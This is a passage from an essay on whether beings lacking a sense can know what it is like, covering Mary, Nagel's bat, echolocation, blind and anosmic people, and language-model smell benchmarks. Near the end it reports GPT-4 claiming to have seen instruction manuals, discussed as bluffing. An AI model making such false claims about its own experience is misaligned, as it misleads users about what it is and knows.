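| The scientists who study Fred | Everything physical about Fred | Their eyes do not separate the two reds | An operation or a transplant |
| Mary | Everything physical about colour vision | She has seen only black and white | Leave the room |

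Mary is the least like a machine, because her eyes and brain presumably work well enough for colour and she lacks only something coloured to look at. Fred's observers are closer to the case in question, because they lack the sensory capacity. Jackson imagined that scientists find out how to make everyone's physiology like Fred's, or that Fred leaves his body to science and surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else. He wrote that people would be thrilled because they would at last know what the extra colour is like, and he used their excitement as evidence that they had not known it before. So the first version of the modern knowledge argument relies on the idea that beings who lack a sensation could gain it through a physical change.

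Broad's exception, that the archangel will know the smell of ammonia if he smells it for himself, has the same effect. Broad does not say how an archangel would smell anything, but his conclusion does not depend on that, because it concerns what can be inferred from the structure of matter. A being may be able to experience a sensation that it could not infer.

The archangel and Mary bear only on step 1 of the four-step argument about machines, and they do not fully establish it. They suggest that physical facts are not enough for knowing what a sensation is like, but they do not show that having the experience is the only other way to know. A false memory trace of the kind Lewis mentioned might also work. Yuri Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like* treats the requirement of past experience as plausible but in tension with another plausible idea, that knowing what something is like means knowing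 the answer to a question. The tension arises because people can usually pass answers to one another, but not experiences.

The thought experiments have no bearing on what a being needs to experience a smell, or on whether a given machine experiences it. A physicalist who accepts one of the replies above should expect a machine to experience the smell if it enters the right physical or functional state, whatever that is. Someone who agrees with Broad should expect a law connecting certain structures with smells, and his argument doesn't require those structures to be made of living tissue. They might have to be, but that would need a separate argument.

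If anything, the archangel's ignorance should make people slower to deny that a machine smells anything. He knows every atom of the human nose and brain, yet he cannot deduce that people smell ammonia. Given the complete plans of a machine with a chemical sensor, he could not deduce that it smells ammonia or that it does not.

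## The bat: senses that humans lack

People do not have a bat's sonar, so they cannot find out what it is like by going somewhere else, the way Mary could find out what red is like by leaving her room. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made the bat example famous in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), eight years before Jackson introduced Mary. He argued that people may lack the concepts they would need to understand such an experience.

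### Nagel's argument

Nagel took a creature to be conscious if there is something it is like, for the creature, to be itself. He needed an animal that readers would accept as conscious but whose senses were very unlike theirs. Wasps and flounders are so distant from humans that readers might doubt they are conscious. Bats are mammals, and most find their way by echolocation. Their calls are mostly too high for people to hear, and their brains use the echoes to work out an object's distance, size, shape and motion. People get much the same information by looking, but Nagel saw no reason to think that echolocating is like seeing, or like anything else a person can experience or imagine.

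Nagel tried to imagine being a bat, with webbed arms and poor eyesight, catching insects in his mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. As far as he could imagine this, he learned only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, when he wanted to know what it is like for the bat. Imagination can add to, take away from and combine material from a person's own experience, but that experience includes no sonar. Locke had said much the same about a scent that nobody has smelt.

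Nagel thought the same barrier exists between people. He could not know what experience is like for someone deaf and blind from birth, and presumably that person could not know what it is like for him. Each can still believe the other has experiences of a definite kind. He also imagined Martians who cannot form any conception of human experience and conclude that there is nothing in particular it is like to be human. People know the Martians would be wrong, so they should not reason the same way about bats.

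### A claim about concepts

Nagel claimed that nobody yet understood how experience could be physical, but he said it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false.

Nagel's reason is that science usually makes progress by setting aside how things appear to a particular kind of creature. A Martian scientist without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge, because how lightning looks to people is no part of what it is. But how an experience seems to the creature having it is exactly what needs explaining, so an account that leaves out the creature's point of view seems to move away from the subject. Nagel compared being told that experiences are physical to an ancient Greek philosopher being told that matter is energy. The statement would be true, but the philosopher would not have the concepts to see how. Jackson's original argument needed the stronger claim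 that Mary lacks a fact that is not physical at all.

Nagel did not think bats were a complete mystery. In a footnote to the 1974 paper, he allowed that understanding comes in degrees, even between people. In a recent commentary, he complained that another writer had seriously misrepresented him as saying that people can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He regarded discoveries about bats' experiences as the kind of result he had hoped for. He also wrote in the commentary that his discussions with Donald Griffin, the zoologist who discovered that bats echolocate, had prompted Griffin's later campaign for the scientific study of animal consciousness.

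### Describing an experience to those who cannot have it

Nagel ended the 1974 paper by proposing an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences, at least in part, in terms that make sense to beings who cannot have them. He suggested starting with humans, by finding concepts that would explain seeing to a person born blind. He thought the explanation would eventually reach a limit, but could go much further than anything available at the time. He found comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" of little use, and expected more from descriptions of how perception is structured.

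Few philosophers took up the proposal until Lee (2022) made it precise in *Objective Phenomenology*. Lee defines a point of view as a set of capacities for experience. A fact is subjective if understanding it requires particular capacities for experience, and objective otherwise. For example, the fact that water is H2O is objective, while the fact that pain feels the way it does is subjective, because understanding it requires a phenomenal concept of pain.

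Lee then asks how anyone could acquire a phenomenal concept. A person might attend to an experience or abstract what several experiences have in common. They might also extrapolate, as Hume thought someone could with a missing shade of blue, or recombine, as when someone who has seen red and heard a trumpet forms an idea of both at once. All these methods start from experiences the person has already had. If a bat's sonar experiences vary in ways that no human experience does, none of the methods will give a human a concept of them. Lee's list also helps clarify the vague phrase "or one close to it" in step 1 of the argument about machines. On this account, a sensation is close enough if someone can get from it to the new one by extrapolating or recombining.

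People can understand the structure of experiences they have never had. Human colour experiences vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so a map of them has three dimensions. Lee imagines learning that one group of an alien's experiences has exactly the structure of human colour experiences, while another varies without limit along seven dimensions. People would not know from this what either group feels like, but they could rule out many possibilities. They would need only the concept of experience and some mathematics to understand the description.

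A similar description of a bat's sonar might specify how many ways its experiences can vary, which echoes seem most alike to it, and whether it experiences an echo as part of a larger scene or by itself. The description would leave out what any of this feels like. Lee accepts that, and adds that a list of felt qualities would be incomplete too, because it would leave out how they are arranged. (Whether a detailed enough arrangement leaves room for only one set of qualities comes up again with maps of odours.)

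Researchers would also struggle to show that the description was right. Lee argues that someone could know every physical fact about a creature, and that it is conscious, and still be unable to deduce whether its experiences vary along one dimension or ten. Researchers would have to infer the answer from the creature's behaviour and from general principles linking brains to experiences, and those principles are disputed.

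Lee thinks any being that has some experience can understand the facts he calls objective, and he sets aside beings that have none. A machine that experienced sight but not smell might therefore understand the structure of smell as the structure of an experience. A machine with no experience could store a map of that structure and answer questions from it, but it would lack the concept of experience that Lee thinks is needed to understand what the map is about.

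### Akins and the boring bat

The philosopher Kathleen Akins thought Nagel had decided too early how much science would leave out. In *A bat without qualities?* (1993), she argues that nobody can tell in advance what science will reveal about an alien point of view. In *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), she examines the neuroscience of the bat and raises the possibility that the bat has no point of view at all.

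Allen-Hermanson sets out Akins's reasoning in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*. Akins rejected the natural assumption that sonar gives the bat something like a picture, with trees and moths in it. She imagined a tiny "wingflapper" inside the bat's brain who flies it by watching dials for the target's distance and direction and for the bat's own speed. The dials correspond to real areas of the bat's auditory cortex. But the wingflapper's decisions are so simple that a basic control system could make them, using rules such as turning sharply upwards when something large looms ahead. The bat hunts in a fixed sequence of stages and seems to drop information that it no longer needs. So perhaps it never combines its signals into a world of lasting objects. If so, Akins suggested, there may be nothing for it to have a point of view on.

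Allen-Hermanson disputes the case against bat consciousness. Many nerve cells in the human auditory cortex, like those in the bat's, respond only to simple features such as pitch or loudness, and nobody takes that to show that humans are unconscious. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat keeps up its final rapid calls or returns to the approach stage instead of restarting its routine, as if it remembered what it was chasing. In one experiment, bats changed their flight and calls when researchers put an obstacle in a familiar flight path, and the changes faded with time, presumably because the bats had learned where the obstacle was. Bats also see better than people commonly think, and field studies suggest that they steer by clumps of trees, fences and rocks. They might therefore have a visual point of view even if their sonar were entirely unconscious.

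The evidence favours Allen-Hermanson on how flexible bats are, but it less clearly settles whether they are conscious. Akins's argument and his reply both rely on the idea that consciousness depends on representations that a creature can use widely in its thinking and acting, and neither of them got that idea from studying bats. Allen-Hermanson also notes that a robot guided by GPS can navigate. By his account, Akins admitted that she had gained very little insight into the bat's subjective state and could take no stand on whether being a bat is like anything.

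More generally, Akins objected to Nagel's assumption that a complete description of what an experience represents could still leave out how it feels. She asked readers to picture a messy office and then remove everything the picture represents, including the papers, the desk, the shapes and the colours, while keeping how it looks. Nobody can do this, so she doubted that anyone has a clear idea of a feel separate from what the experience represents. Allen-Hermanson agrees that the two always occur together but denies that this means one can be derived from the other. A person with a full account of what the bat's sonar represents might still have no idea how those things seem to the bat.

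The philosopher Patricia Churchland thinks this asks too much of a theory. Understanding pregnancy does not make anyone pregnant, she pointed out, so there is no reason understanding the neuroscience of smelling mint should make anyone smell mint. Allen-Hermanson replies that a person can grasp every concept in the theory of pregnancy without being pregnant, but the concept of a minty smell may be available only to those who have smelled mint or can imagine it. If so, a theory that did not supply this concept would be incomplete, even though no theory is supposed to produce the smell.

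### People who echolocate

Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane. Nagel suggested in a footnote that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's far more refined sonar is like.

Neuroanthropology's *Getting around by sound* (2011) describes echolocation as a capacity of any human being, although experts such as Daniel Kish also need long practice and a community that supports the skill. Schwitzgebel and Gordon (2000) list some of the cues. Reflected sound changes in pitch and timbre with the distance of a surface, and as a listener moves, near objects change position faster than far ones. These cues are available to sighted as well as blind people.

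Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation in Early and Late Blind Echolocation Experts*, scanned the brains of two blind men who echolocated every day using tongue clicks. One had lost his sight as a baby and the other at 14. The researchers used small microphones in the men's ears to record their clicks and the echoes from objects, including a tree, a car and a lamp post. In the scanner, the men heard these recordings and copies that kept the clicks but not the echoes. The echoes produced extra activity in the part of the cortex that handles early vision in sighted people, more strongly in the man who went blind as a baby. The researchers found no such difference in the auditory cortex, and no extra activity in the visual cortex of two sighted people who did not echolocate. With only two experts, the study cannot show how common this pattern is.

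In *Human Click-Based Echolocation*, Norman and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary people could learn to echolocate by training 12 blind and 14 sighted people, aged 21 to 79, in 20 sessions over ten weeks. The participants used clicks to judge the size and orientation of objects, and found their way through virtual mazes by listening to recorded clicks and echoes. Both groups improved considerably on every measure, and some participants came to do about as well as experts on some tasks. Neither age nor blindness limited how fast they learned. Three months later, all the blind participants said they got around better, and 83 per cent of them reported more independence and wellbeing.

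These results show that people can learn from echoes where things are and what they are like, but not that people have a bat's experience. A walker who read a wall's distance as a number on a sonar display would have some of the bat's information but presumably none of its experience. A trained echolocator is closer to the bat than this walker is, because they hear the echoes and, with practice, may simply notice the wall.

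Allen-Hermanson thinks echolocation is just a form of hearing, so the odd auditory experiences of expert human echolocators give some idea of what it is like for a bat. Bats and people are both mammals, and both use ears and an auditory cortex to echolocate. In Lee's terms, a person could extrapolate from human echoes to finer and faster ones.

The extrapolation from human to bat echolocation would be a long one. A Brains Blog post on one human echolocator repeats the explanation that people get a coarser result than bats because they send out slower and lower sounds. It suggests trying a machine that emits faster and higher ones, though people could not hear most bats' calls unless the machine also lowered the pitch of the echoes. And if the bat's sonar experiences vary in some way that human hearing does not, finer detail will not reproduce that variation. The brain scans do not settle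 the question, because a blind person's visual cortex may process echoes without the echoes looking like anything, and even if they did look like something to a person, they might not to a bat.

Even skilled echolocators can't always be relied on to describe the experience. In a 1944 experiment by Supa and colleagues, one of the two blind participants was convinced that he avoided obstacles through sensations in the skin of his forehead, and that sound only distracted him. He changed his mind after a long series of trials and several collisions. He had the skill and whatever experience goes with it, but he was wrong about which sense he was using. So a person who learned to echolocate might share something with a bat and still be a poor judge of what it was.

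A person trained to echolocate probably has a better idea of the bat's experience than someone who has only read about it. How much better depends on how alike the two experiences are, which nobody knows how to measure.

### The view from the other side

If people cannot conceive of some experiences, other beings may be unable to conceive of human ones, but bats are a poor example of this. In *Do Bats Know What it is Like to be Human?*, McGinn argues that bats have all five human senses, though some are less sharp, as well as sonar. They therefore have some idea of what human sensations are like, whereas humans lack one of the bats' senses. He considers the objection that bats are not clever enough to know what human sensations are like. If so, they lack the ability to think about human experience rather than the sensations themselves.

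For each side to be ignorant of the other's sensations, each must lack a sense that the other has. This might be true of humans and Nagel's Martians, or of humans and some machines. Suppose a robot could detect carbon monoxide and magnetic fields but could not smell. Suppose also, and this is a much larger assumption, that it was conscious and that these signals felt like something to it. People could study its circuits to map which signals it treated as alike, and it could do the same for people who smell coffee. Both maps might be accurate, but the robot still would not know what coffee smells like, and people would not know what detecting carbon monoxide feels like to the robot.

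## People born without smell or colour vision

People born without smell or sight offer the best evidence on how much someone can learn about a sense they lack, because nobody doubts that they have experiences, as one might with a robot or even a bat. They also grow up among people who talk about the missing sense every day, an advantage that people studying bats don't have.

### A cook who cannot smell

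*Scent, Sentence, Sentience* (2026) is an essay by Kartik Chandra, a cognitive scientist at MIT who was born without a sense of smell, a condition called congenital anosmia. He says about 1 in 10,000 people have it. When he was eight, his teacher handed out jelly beans and asked the class to guess the flavours from the colours. A friend secretly ate a yellow one and changed his answer to blueberry. To Chandra, the yellow bean tasted like every other jelly bean, sweet and slightly sour, because most of what people call taste reaches them through the nose. He copied his friend's answers. Until that morning he had not noticed that he was missing anything, and for a long time afterwards he thought he was just bad at smelling.

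He found it easy to hide that he could not smell. By watching and listening to people, he worked out that smells get weaker with distance, as sights and sounds do, but can go round corners and linger. He believes in smells, as he believes in electrons, because they explain what he observes. He knows when to call a smell delicate or acrid, and will tell a colleague that a fault "reeks" of a bug in the code. His friends say he cooks well. He can substitute one spice for another, and he is sure he has made dishes that nobody had made before. Some facts still surprise him. He was 23 when he learned that people can smell metal, but he could assume at once that this smell also gets weaker with distance.

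This is one man's testimony, and he admits that he wants to believe he understands smell. He doesn't report comparing his cooking with that of people who can smell. He can still taste sweet, sour, salty and bitter food and feel temperature, texture and pain in his mouth, so some of his skill may come from these senses. But his account is believable, and it agrees fairly well with what researchers have found in blind people.

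Chandra then compares himself with a chatbot. He thinks that today's AI systems are "bullshitting", meaning that they produce text without regard for whether it is true. But neither he nor ChatGPT has ever smelled anything, and his laboratory looks for the same kind of evidence of understanding in machines that he offers for his own understanding of smell: he uses the words figuratively, handles new situations and absorbs new facts. He imagines defending himself in court, where he argues that blind children know sheep are white, while a program that learns from word counts might conclude that they are black, because "black sheep" is the more common phrase. He tries this on ChatGPT in front of the jury, and the demonstration fails. He then points out that ChatGPT needed far more text and energy than he did. The foreman answers that the jury wants to know what each of them has learned and what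 they do with it, and that how they learned it is irrelevant.

He can talk seriously about spices but has no favourite among them, and he writes that "my theory of smell stops at pleasure". He says a language model will readily explain why it likes absinthe, which he could not do.

This may be a good reason for Chandra to trust himself, but it would not help anyone else much in judging a machine. A developer can train a model to say that it has no favourite smell, and Chandra mentions models that will only say why a hypothetical person might like absinthe. His childhood also suggests that self-reports can be mistaken, since at seven he would presumably have wrongly told anyone who asked that he could smell.

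### Kelli and the jack-in-the-box

Chandra takes some comfort from a blind girl called Kelli, whom the cognitive scientists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described in their 1985 book *Language and Experience*. They wanted to know what a child blind from birth could learn about words such as "look" and "see". As Chandra retells it, they and Kelli tricked her mother by closing a jack-in-the-box and asking her to search for Jack. When they questioned Kelli, she said that her mother had looked but had not seen.

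Landau and Gleitman argued that Kelli knew the difference between looking and seeing by age two, although surely nobody had explained it to her. They thought she could have picked it up from grammar. English speakers say "Look at it!" but hardly ever "See it!", because people can be told to act, but not to succeed in perceiving something. They ask "Do you see?" but rarely "Do you look?", because anyone can watch a person looking, while only that person knows whether they see. A child who notices which verbs appear in commands and which in questions has a clue that looking is an action and seeing is a state it may lead to.

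The story alone is weak evidence, because a child who guessed would get both answers right one time in four, and Kelli might have taken "see" to mean "find". But even "find" would be a decent first idea of what seeing is for, and other observations also suggest that she understood something about sight. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) cites Landau and Gleitman's finding that at four Kelli knew that colours belong to physical things and that only the eyes can perceive them. She also knew that milk was white, grass was green and her dog was golden.

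Chandra wonders whether he learned the difference between sniffing and smelling in the same way. He also mentions the phrase "to smell of" something, which correctly suggests that the thing gives up part of itself to the person smelling it.

### Elephants with fur

Kelli was only one child, but Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth, most of them on several tasks, and compared them with two groups of sighted people, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers measured how closely the blind group's piles matched those of the sighted group. They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their own piles, judging this by how few words they used and how often they chose the same words.

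| Animals sorted by | Match between blind and sighted groups (1 is perfect) | Ease of description (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

When judging what animals look like, blind participants did worst on colour, and every blind participant's colour piles could be told apart from those of the sighted group. If blind people learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people describe it in a word or two.

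Kim and colleagues think that blind people work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. This explains their mistakes well. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30 per cent said the same of elephants, a sensible guess about a land mammal. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, but most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. More blind than sighted participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as most fish do. Shark scales are too fine to see easily. Colour is harder to work out in this way, because very different animals, such as polar bears, swans and sheep, can all be white.

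Kim and colleagues admit they cannot fully rule out an older explanation, taken from Locke, that missing an experience makes even plain facts about it harder to remember. On this account, a sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect the word with a remembered white, while a blind person can connect it only with other words. Blind people have felt round things, so they can connect "round" with a remembered shape.

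Another possible explanation is that people seldom mention the colours of animals. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, a reply to the study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn typical animal colours. If so, the low score for colour is mostly a gap in general knowledge. A sighted person who had never seen or heard of a flamingo would not know to put it with the pig either, even though they know what pink looks like.

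### Strawberries and stop signs

A later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), looked at whether blind people understand why things have the colours they do. According to Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021), the researchers asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people about 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also gave similar answers about objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power. Nobody could have remembered the colours of those objects, so the participants must have relied on a general idea of what colour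 is for.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked a similar question about the number of colours an object has. They gave 19 blind and 59 sighted adults the names of 60 objects in matched pairs, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups attributed more colours to the objects that need them for their function. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

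The researchers also gave the questions to a 2023 version of GPT-4 that had learned only from text. Its estimates were similar to those of both groups, though people's estimates agreed more closely with one another than with GPT-4's. To explain its answer about instruction manuals, it wrote, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it had never seen one. The blind participant explained that a manual needs one colour to be easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4's explanation fits Chandra's worry about bluffing fairly well, though it is one example from an old model.

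Blind people can also know an object's colour and make little use of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. They seem to know that bananas are yellow in the way they might know which country bananas come from, without treating the colour as a reason to group bananas with lemons.

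### The colour circle from names alone

People who can see colours know how they are related, for instance that orange lies between red and yellow. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, Shepard and Cooper (1992) tested whether this knowledge requires colour vision. They had people rank every pair of nine colour names by similarity. They then used a statistical method to build a similarity space, a flat map on which colours that people had judged alike lay close together.

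For people with normal colour vision, the names form a circle in rainbow order, with violet joining back to red. People with the common forms of colour blindness produced the same circle when they had only the names to go on. When they saw the colours themselves, the circle collapsed, bringing red and green together, because those colours looked alike to them. They had learned from other people that red and green are very different, and could use this knowledge without seeing the difference.

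A rod monochromat also took part, a person who sees no colours because their eyes work almost entirely with rods, the receptors for dim light. This person's rankings by name came roughly close to those of people with normal colour vision. The totally blind participants did worse, and all of them fell outside the normal range. Marmor (1978), who had read an early report of this research, gives the number of blind participants as six in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*. The blind participants' colour names fell into two clusters, one warm and one cool, with almost no trace of a circle.

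Marmor repeated the test with 16 students blind from birth, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15, and 16 who could see. This time the students born blind produced a circle, which differed from the others only in that gold and yellow were swapped, as were purple and violet. But they disagreed with one another much more than the other students did. The shared map accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted students' rankings but only 44 per cent in the rankings of those born blind. Some of them evidently knew the circle well and others hardly at all, so Shepard and Cooper, who tested only six people, may have missed those who knew it.

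The blind students who had thought of the rainbow or a colour wheel did no better than the rest. Most said they had learned about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, or from advice on how to dress for sighted people. Blind people also pick up looser associations from the way sighted people talk. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

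This makes a famous joke of Locke's look a little unfair. Locke told of a studious blind man who boasted that he finally knew what scarlet was and, when asked, said it was like the sound of a trumpet. *Aligning sensations* points out that sighted people often call red a loud colour. The blind man had learned something true about how people respond to scarlet. But Locke's point was that the man still didn't know what scarlet looks like, and nothing in these studies shows that he did.

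### A vision scientist who saw no colours

Knut Nordby was a vision scientist and a complete achromat, a person with no colour vision at all. He was about as close as anyone has come to being a real Mary. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat* (1990), he described what he saw and how he managed.

A scientist in Nordby's position can learn the same science of colour as Mary, but he cannot look at a ripe tomato and find out whether the science has left anything out. Leaving a room would not have helped Nordby, because his own eyes kept him from seeing colour.

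His colleagues had the opposite problem, and he wrote the account because friends and collaborators asked him to. They had all seen black-and-white photographs, but these may not look to someone with colour vision the way the world looked to him. He warned that his memories might have become distorted and might not apply to other achromats, and he tried to separate what other sources could confirm from anecdote. Readers of Chandra's essay need to make the same allowances themselves.

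### The gap that telling leaves

Much of what the blind participants lacked was ordinary information that a friend could supply in a sentence, but other things are harder to convey. Marmor thought that if her students who were born blind suddenly gained sight, they would not be able to point to the things that colour words refer to. Chandra would not recognise coffee by smell alone if he gained a sense of smell tomorrow, and at present he has no wish to drink it for its smell.

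On one view, Chandra lacks only abilities and preferences. He can't tell two jelly beans apart with his eyes shut, call the smell of coffee to mind or crave it. This view extends Lewis's claim that knowing what an experience is like is an ability. It also explains why Chandra's anosmia was so easy to hide, since people rarely test adults for these abilities.

Preferences don't seem to belong on the list, though. Someone who is indifferent to coffee knows how it smells just as well as someone who craves it. The children in Chandra's class did not have to like blueberry to agree that the yellow bean tasted of it. Chandra could not taste any difference between the beans, so he could not prefer one flavour to another. He probably notices the lack of pleasure most because he can learn from other people which words go with which smells, but they seldom explain why a smell, such as that of a scented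 candle, is enjoyable enough to spend so much money on.

The abilities are harder to dismiss. Suppose Chandra carried a sensor that displayed the name of whatever was in the air. He could then tell coffee from tea in the dark, and might come to look forward to the word "coffee", but few people would say he knew what coffee smells like. A follower of Lewis would answer that the relevant abilities are recognising coffee by its smell and imagining that smell. That is a fair answer, but it describes those abilities by referring to the experience. It is simpler to say that Chandra lacks the abilities and preferences because he lacks the experience.

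On this reading, the gap is the quale, the felt experience itself. The studies of blind people cannot confirm this, because they measure only answers, and a person can give the right answers without having the experience. Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants did so when they placed red and green on opposite sides of the colour circle.

Even so, Chandra has a good idea of what sort of thing he is missing. He knows what it is to enjoy music or the taste of sugar, so he can suppose that coffee gives other people something similar. A machine that had learned the same facts about coffee, but had never enjoyed or sensed anything, could not make that comparison.

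## Language models tested on smell

A language model trained only on text can learn about smell only from what people have written. Chandra, who has never smelled anything, worried that chatbots might know about smell in much the same way he does. Researchers have tested how much models can learn about smells from text. Their results are much weaker evidence of whether a model experiences anything, because people who can smell wrote the text.

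### How text can produce a map of smells

Words for similar things tend to appear near the same words. "Lemon" and "mandarin" both turn up near "peel" and "juice", while "musk" turns up near "perfume" and "warm". A program can learn this pattern by guessing words from their neighbours. It gives each word a list of numbers, which are random at first, and adjusts them slightly after each bad guess. Words with similar neighbours require similar guesses, so they end up with similar numbers. If the numbers serve as coordinates on a map, lemon lies closer to mandarin than to musk. *From meaning to perception* (2022) aimed to produce such a map from descriptions of perfumes that list the scents in each one.

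Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a larger map in *AromaGen*. From a collection of web text with nearly three billion words, they took 92,120 sentences related to smell or taste and found 3,558 words that tend to occur in such sentences. They used a program called Word2Vec to give each word a position, then looked for the directions in which the positions varied most. The main direction ran from pleasant smells to unpleasant ones, though nobody had told the program that some smells are nicer than others. The next ran from concrete sources of smells to more abstract or evaluative words.

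The researchers then chose 12 scents to cover the map and had a language model mix them to match descriptions. In a test with 60 people and 50 real smells, participants picked the smell a mixture was meant to match from three options more often than chance. The wrong options were unrelated smells, so participants could identify a mixture as orange even if it didn't smell very close to orange. People who could smell the scents also had to correct the system along the way. For example, the first scent chosen for the roasted and smoky part of the map, which includes coffee, was birch tar oil, but it smelled too much like a barbecue to work for coffee.

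### A thousand questions about smell

For *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), Makri, Minsky and colleagues wrote 1,010 questions in eight tasks and gave them to 21 model configurations. Some configurations were the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning. The models could not search the web.

| Task | Questions | What the model has to do | Best score (%) | Score from guessing (%) |
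|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odour or none | 175 | Decide whether people can smell a molecule | 92.0 | 50 |
| Main descriptor | 175 | Choose one of four words for its smell | 80.0 | 25 |
| Intensity | 175 | Choose the stronger-smelling of two molecules | 74.9 | 50 |
| Pleasantness | 175 | Choose the more pleasant of two molecules | 74.9 | 50 |
| All descriptors | 100 | Choose every word that applies from a list of 138 | 42.2 | Partial credit |
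| Mixtures | 100 | Judge how alike two mixtures smell, on a four-step scale | 35.0 | 25 |
| Receptors | 80 | Choose the human smell receptors that a molecule activates | 52.8 | Partial credit |
| Source | 30 | Work out from a list of molecules which of four things they come from | 80.0 | 25 |

Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model tested, had the best overall score, averaging 64.4 per cent across the eight tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 62.0, so later models may well do better, though nobody seems to have published their scores yet.

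The questions varied widely in difficulty. Of the 830 with a single answer, 390 were answered correctly by every model and 113 by none. In one example, people rated the smell of hexan-2-one far stronger than that of pyrazine, at 72 points to 21, but all three models whose answers the paper prints chose pyrazine.

Makri and colleagues wrote each question in two versions, one with the molecule's name and one with its structure in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a string of characters. Every model did better with names, by 2.4 to 18.9 percentage points and about 7 on average. The researchers concluded that models rely mainly on associations between words and much less on reasoning about structure. For example, the word "spicy" applied to nine molecules, and 11 of the 21 configurations missed it every time. In the reasoning that the researchers examined, models found it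 only when they linked a molecule's name to another molecule that people describe as smelling like cumin.

The strongest models, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each kept more than 95 per cent of their score when they had only a molecule's structure. They may have worked out the smell from the structure, or they may have recognised the molecule and recalled what people had written about it. The benchmark cannot easily distinguish between these explanations, because it uses molecules that researchers had already studied. Extra room to reason raised scores by no more than about two points, which fits recall somewhat better.

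Different languages also seem to contain different information about smell. One DeepSeek model answered the descriptor questions in 21 languages, and its pooled answers separated the right words from the wrong ones with a score of 0.828, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pooling only its English, German and Swedish answers gave a score of 0.778.

### Why mixtures defeat the models

For the mixture questions, models compared two blends of two to ten molecules each. They scored between 18 and 35 per cent, when guessing would give 25. They did even worse on the 50 pairs that people had found similar, where the best model got 11 right. The model with the highest overall score, a DeepSeek model, answered "strongly dissimilar" more often than most, and this was often the right answer for the other pairs.

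As a shortcut, the models counted the molecules that the two mixtures had in common and treated a low count as a sign that the mixtures smelled different. Their accuracy reached about 85 per cent when similar mixtures shared nine molecules, but fell almost to zero when they shared two or fewer. Nine of the 25 pairs that people found most alike had no molecules in common.

Two mixtures can produce similar combinations of receptor responses without sharing an ingredient, because different molecules can activate some of the same receptor types. A model that analyzes the molecules one at a time cannot detect this similarity unless it can also estimate their joint effect.

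The models more likely failed because people have written very little about how one laboratory blend compares with another than because the models have never smelled anything. Programs trained on molecular structure, which the next section covers, have never smelled anything either, yet they predict the similarity of mixtures much more accurately. A perfumer given the same two lists of chemicals might not do much better than the language models. People have written a great deal about which molecules are in coffee or chocolate, which would also explain why three models identified the source of a list of molecules 80 per cent of the time, even though some of the lists were very long.

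### Earlier tests and smaller models

Most other studies used models that are now old or were small to begin with, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT models on pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre, but not smell. The models judged how alike stimuli were, and their answers correlated with people's in all six domains. The colour answers reproduced the colour wheel, much as Marmor's students who were born blind had produced a colour circle from names. But the models received the colours as codes that specify amounts of red, green and blue light, so they could have derived part of the wheel by arithmetic. The researchers regarded their results as a lower bound on how much language reveals about perception, since a better model might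 extract more.

In *Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), forty people sniffed scents and described them without naming them, and a system built on an OpenAI text model tried to pick the right one out of 20. With up to three guesses per round, it succeeded in 22 of 80 rounds, or 27.5 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent expected from three different random guesses. When people instead described how one scent differed from another, and the system had up to five guesses, it succeeded in 37.5 per cent of rounds. In the first task it always found lemon and never found rose or rosemary, though each scent came up only four times. One participant described rosemary as a fresh, green plant that goes with stew or chicken, and the system sometimes guessed eucalyptus from such descriptions.

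The system compared each description with a catalogue entry for each scent, which put it at a disadvantage. The entry for rosemary, for example, gave the plant's Latin name and a chemical registry number. Mentioning a food often cooked with rosemary, such as roast chicken, might have helped more. The overall score does not reflect this disadvantage, so it is weak evidence about what the model had learned about smells.

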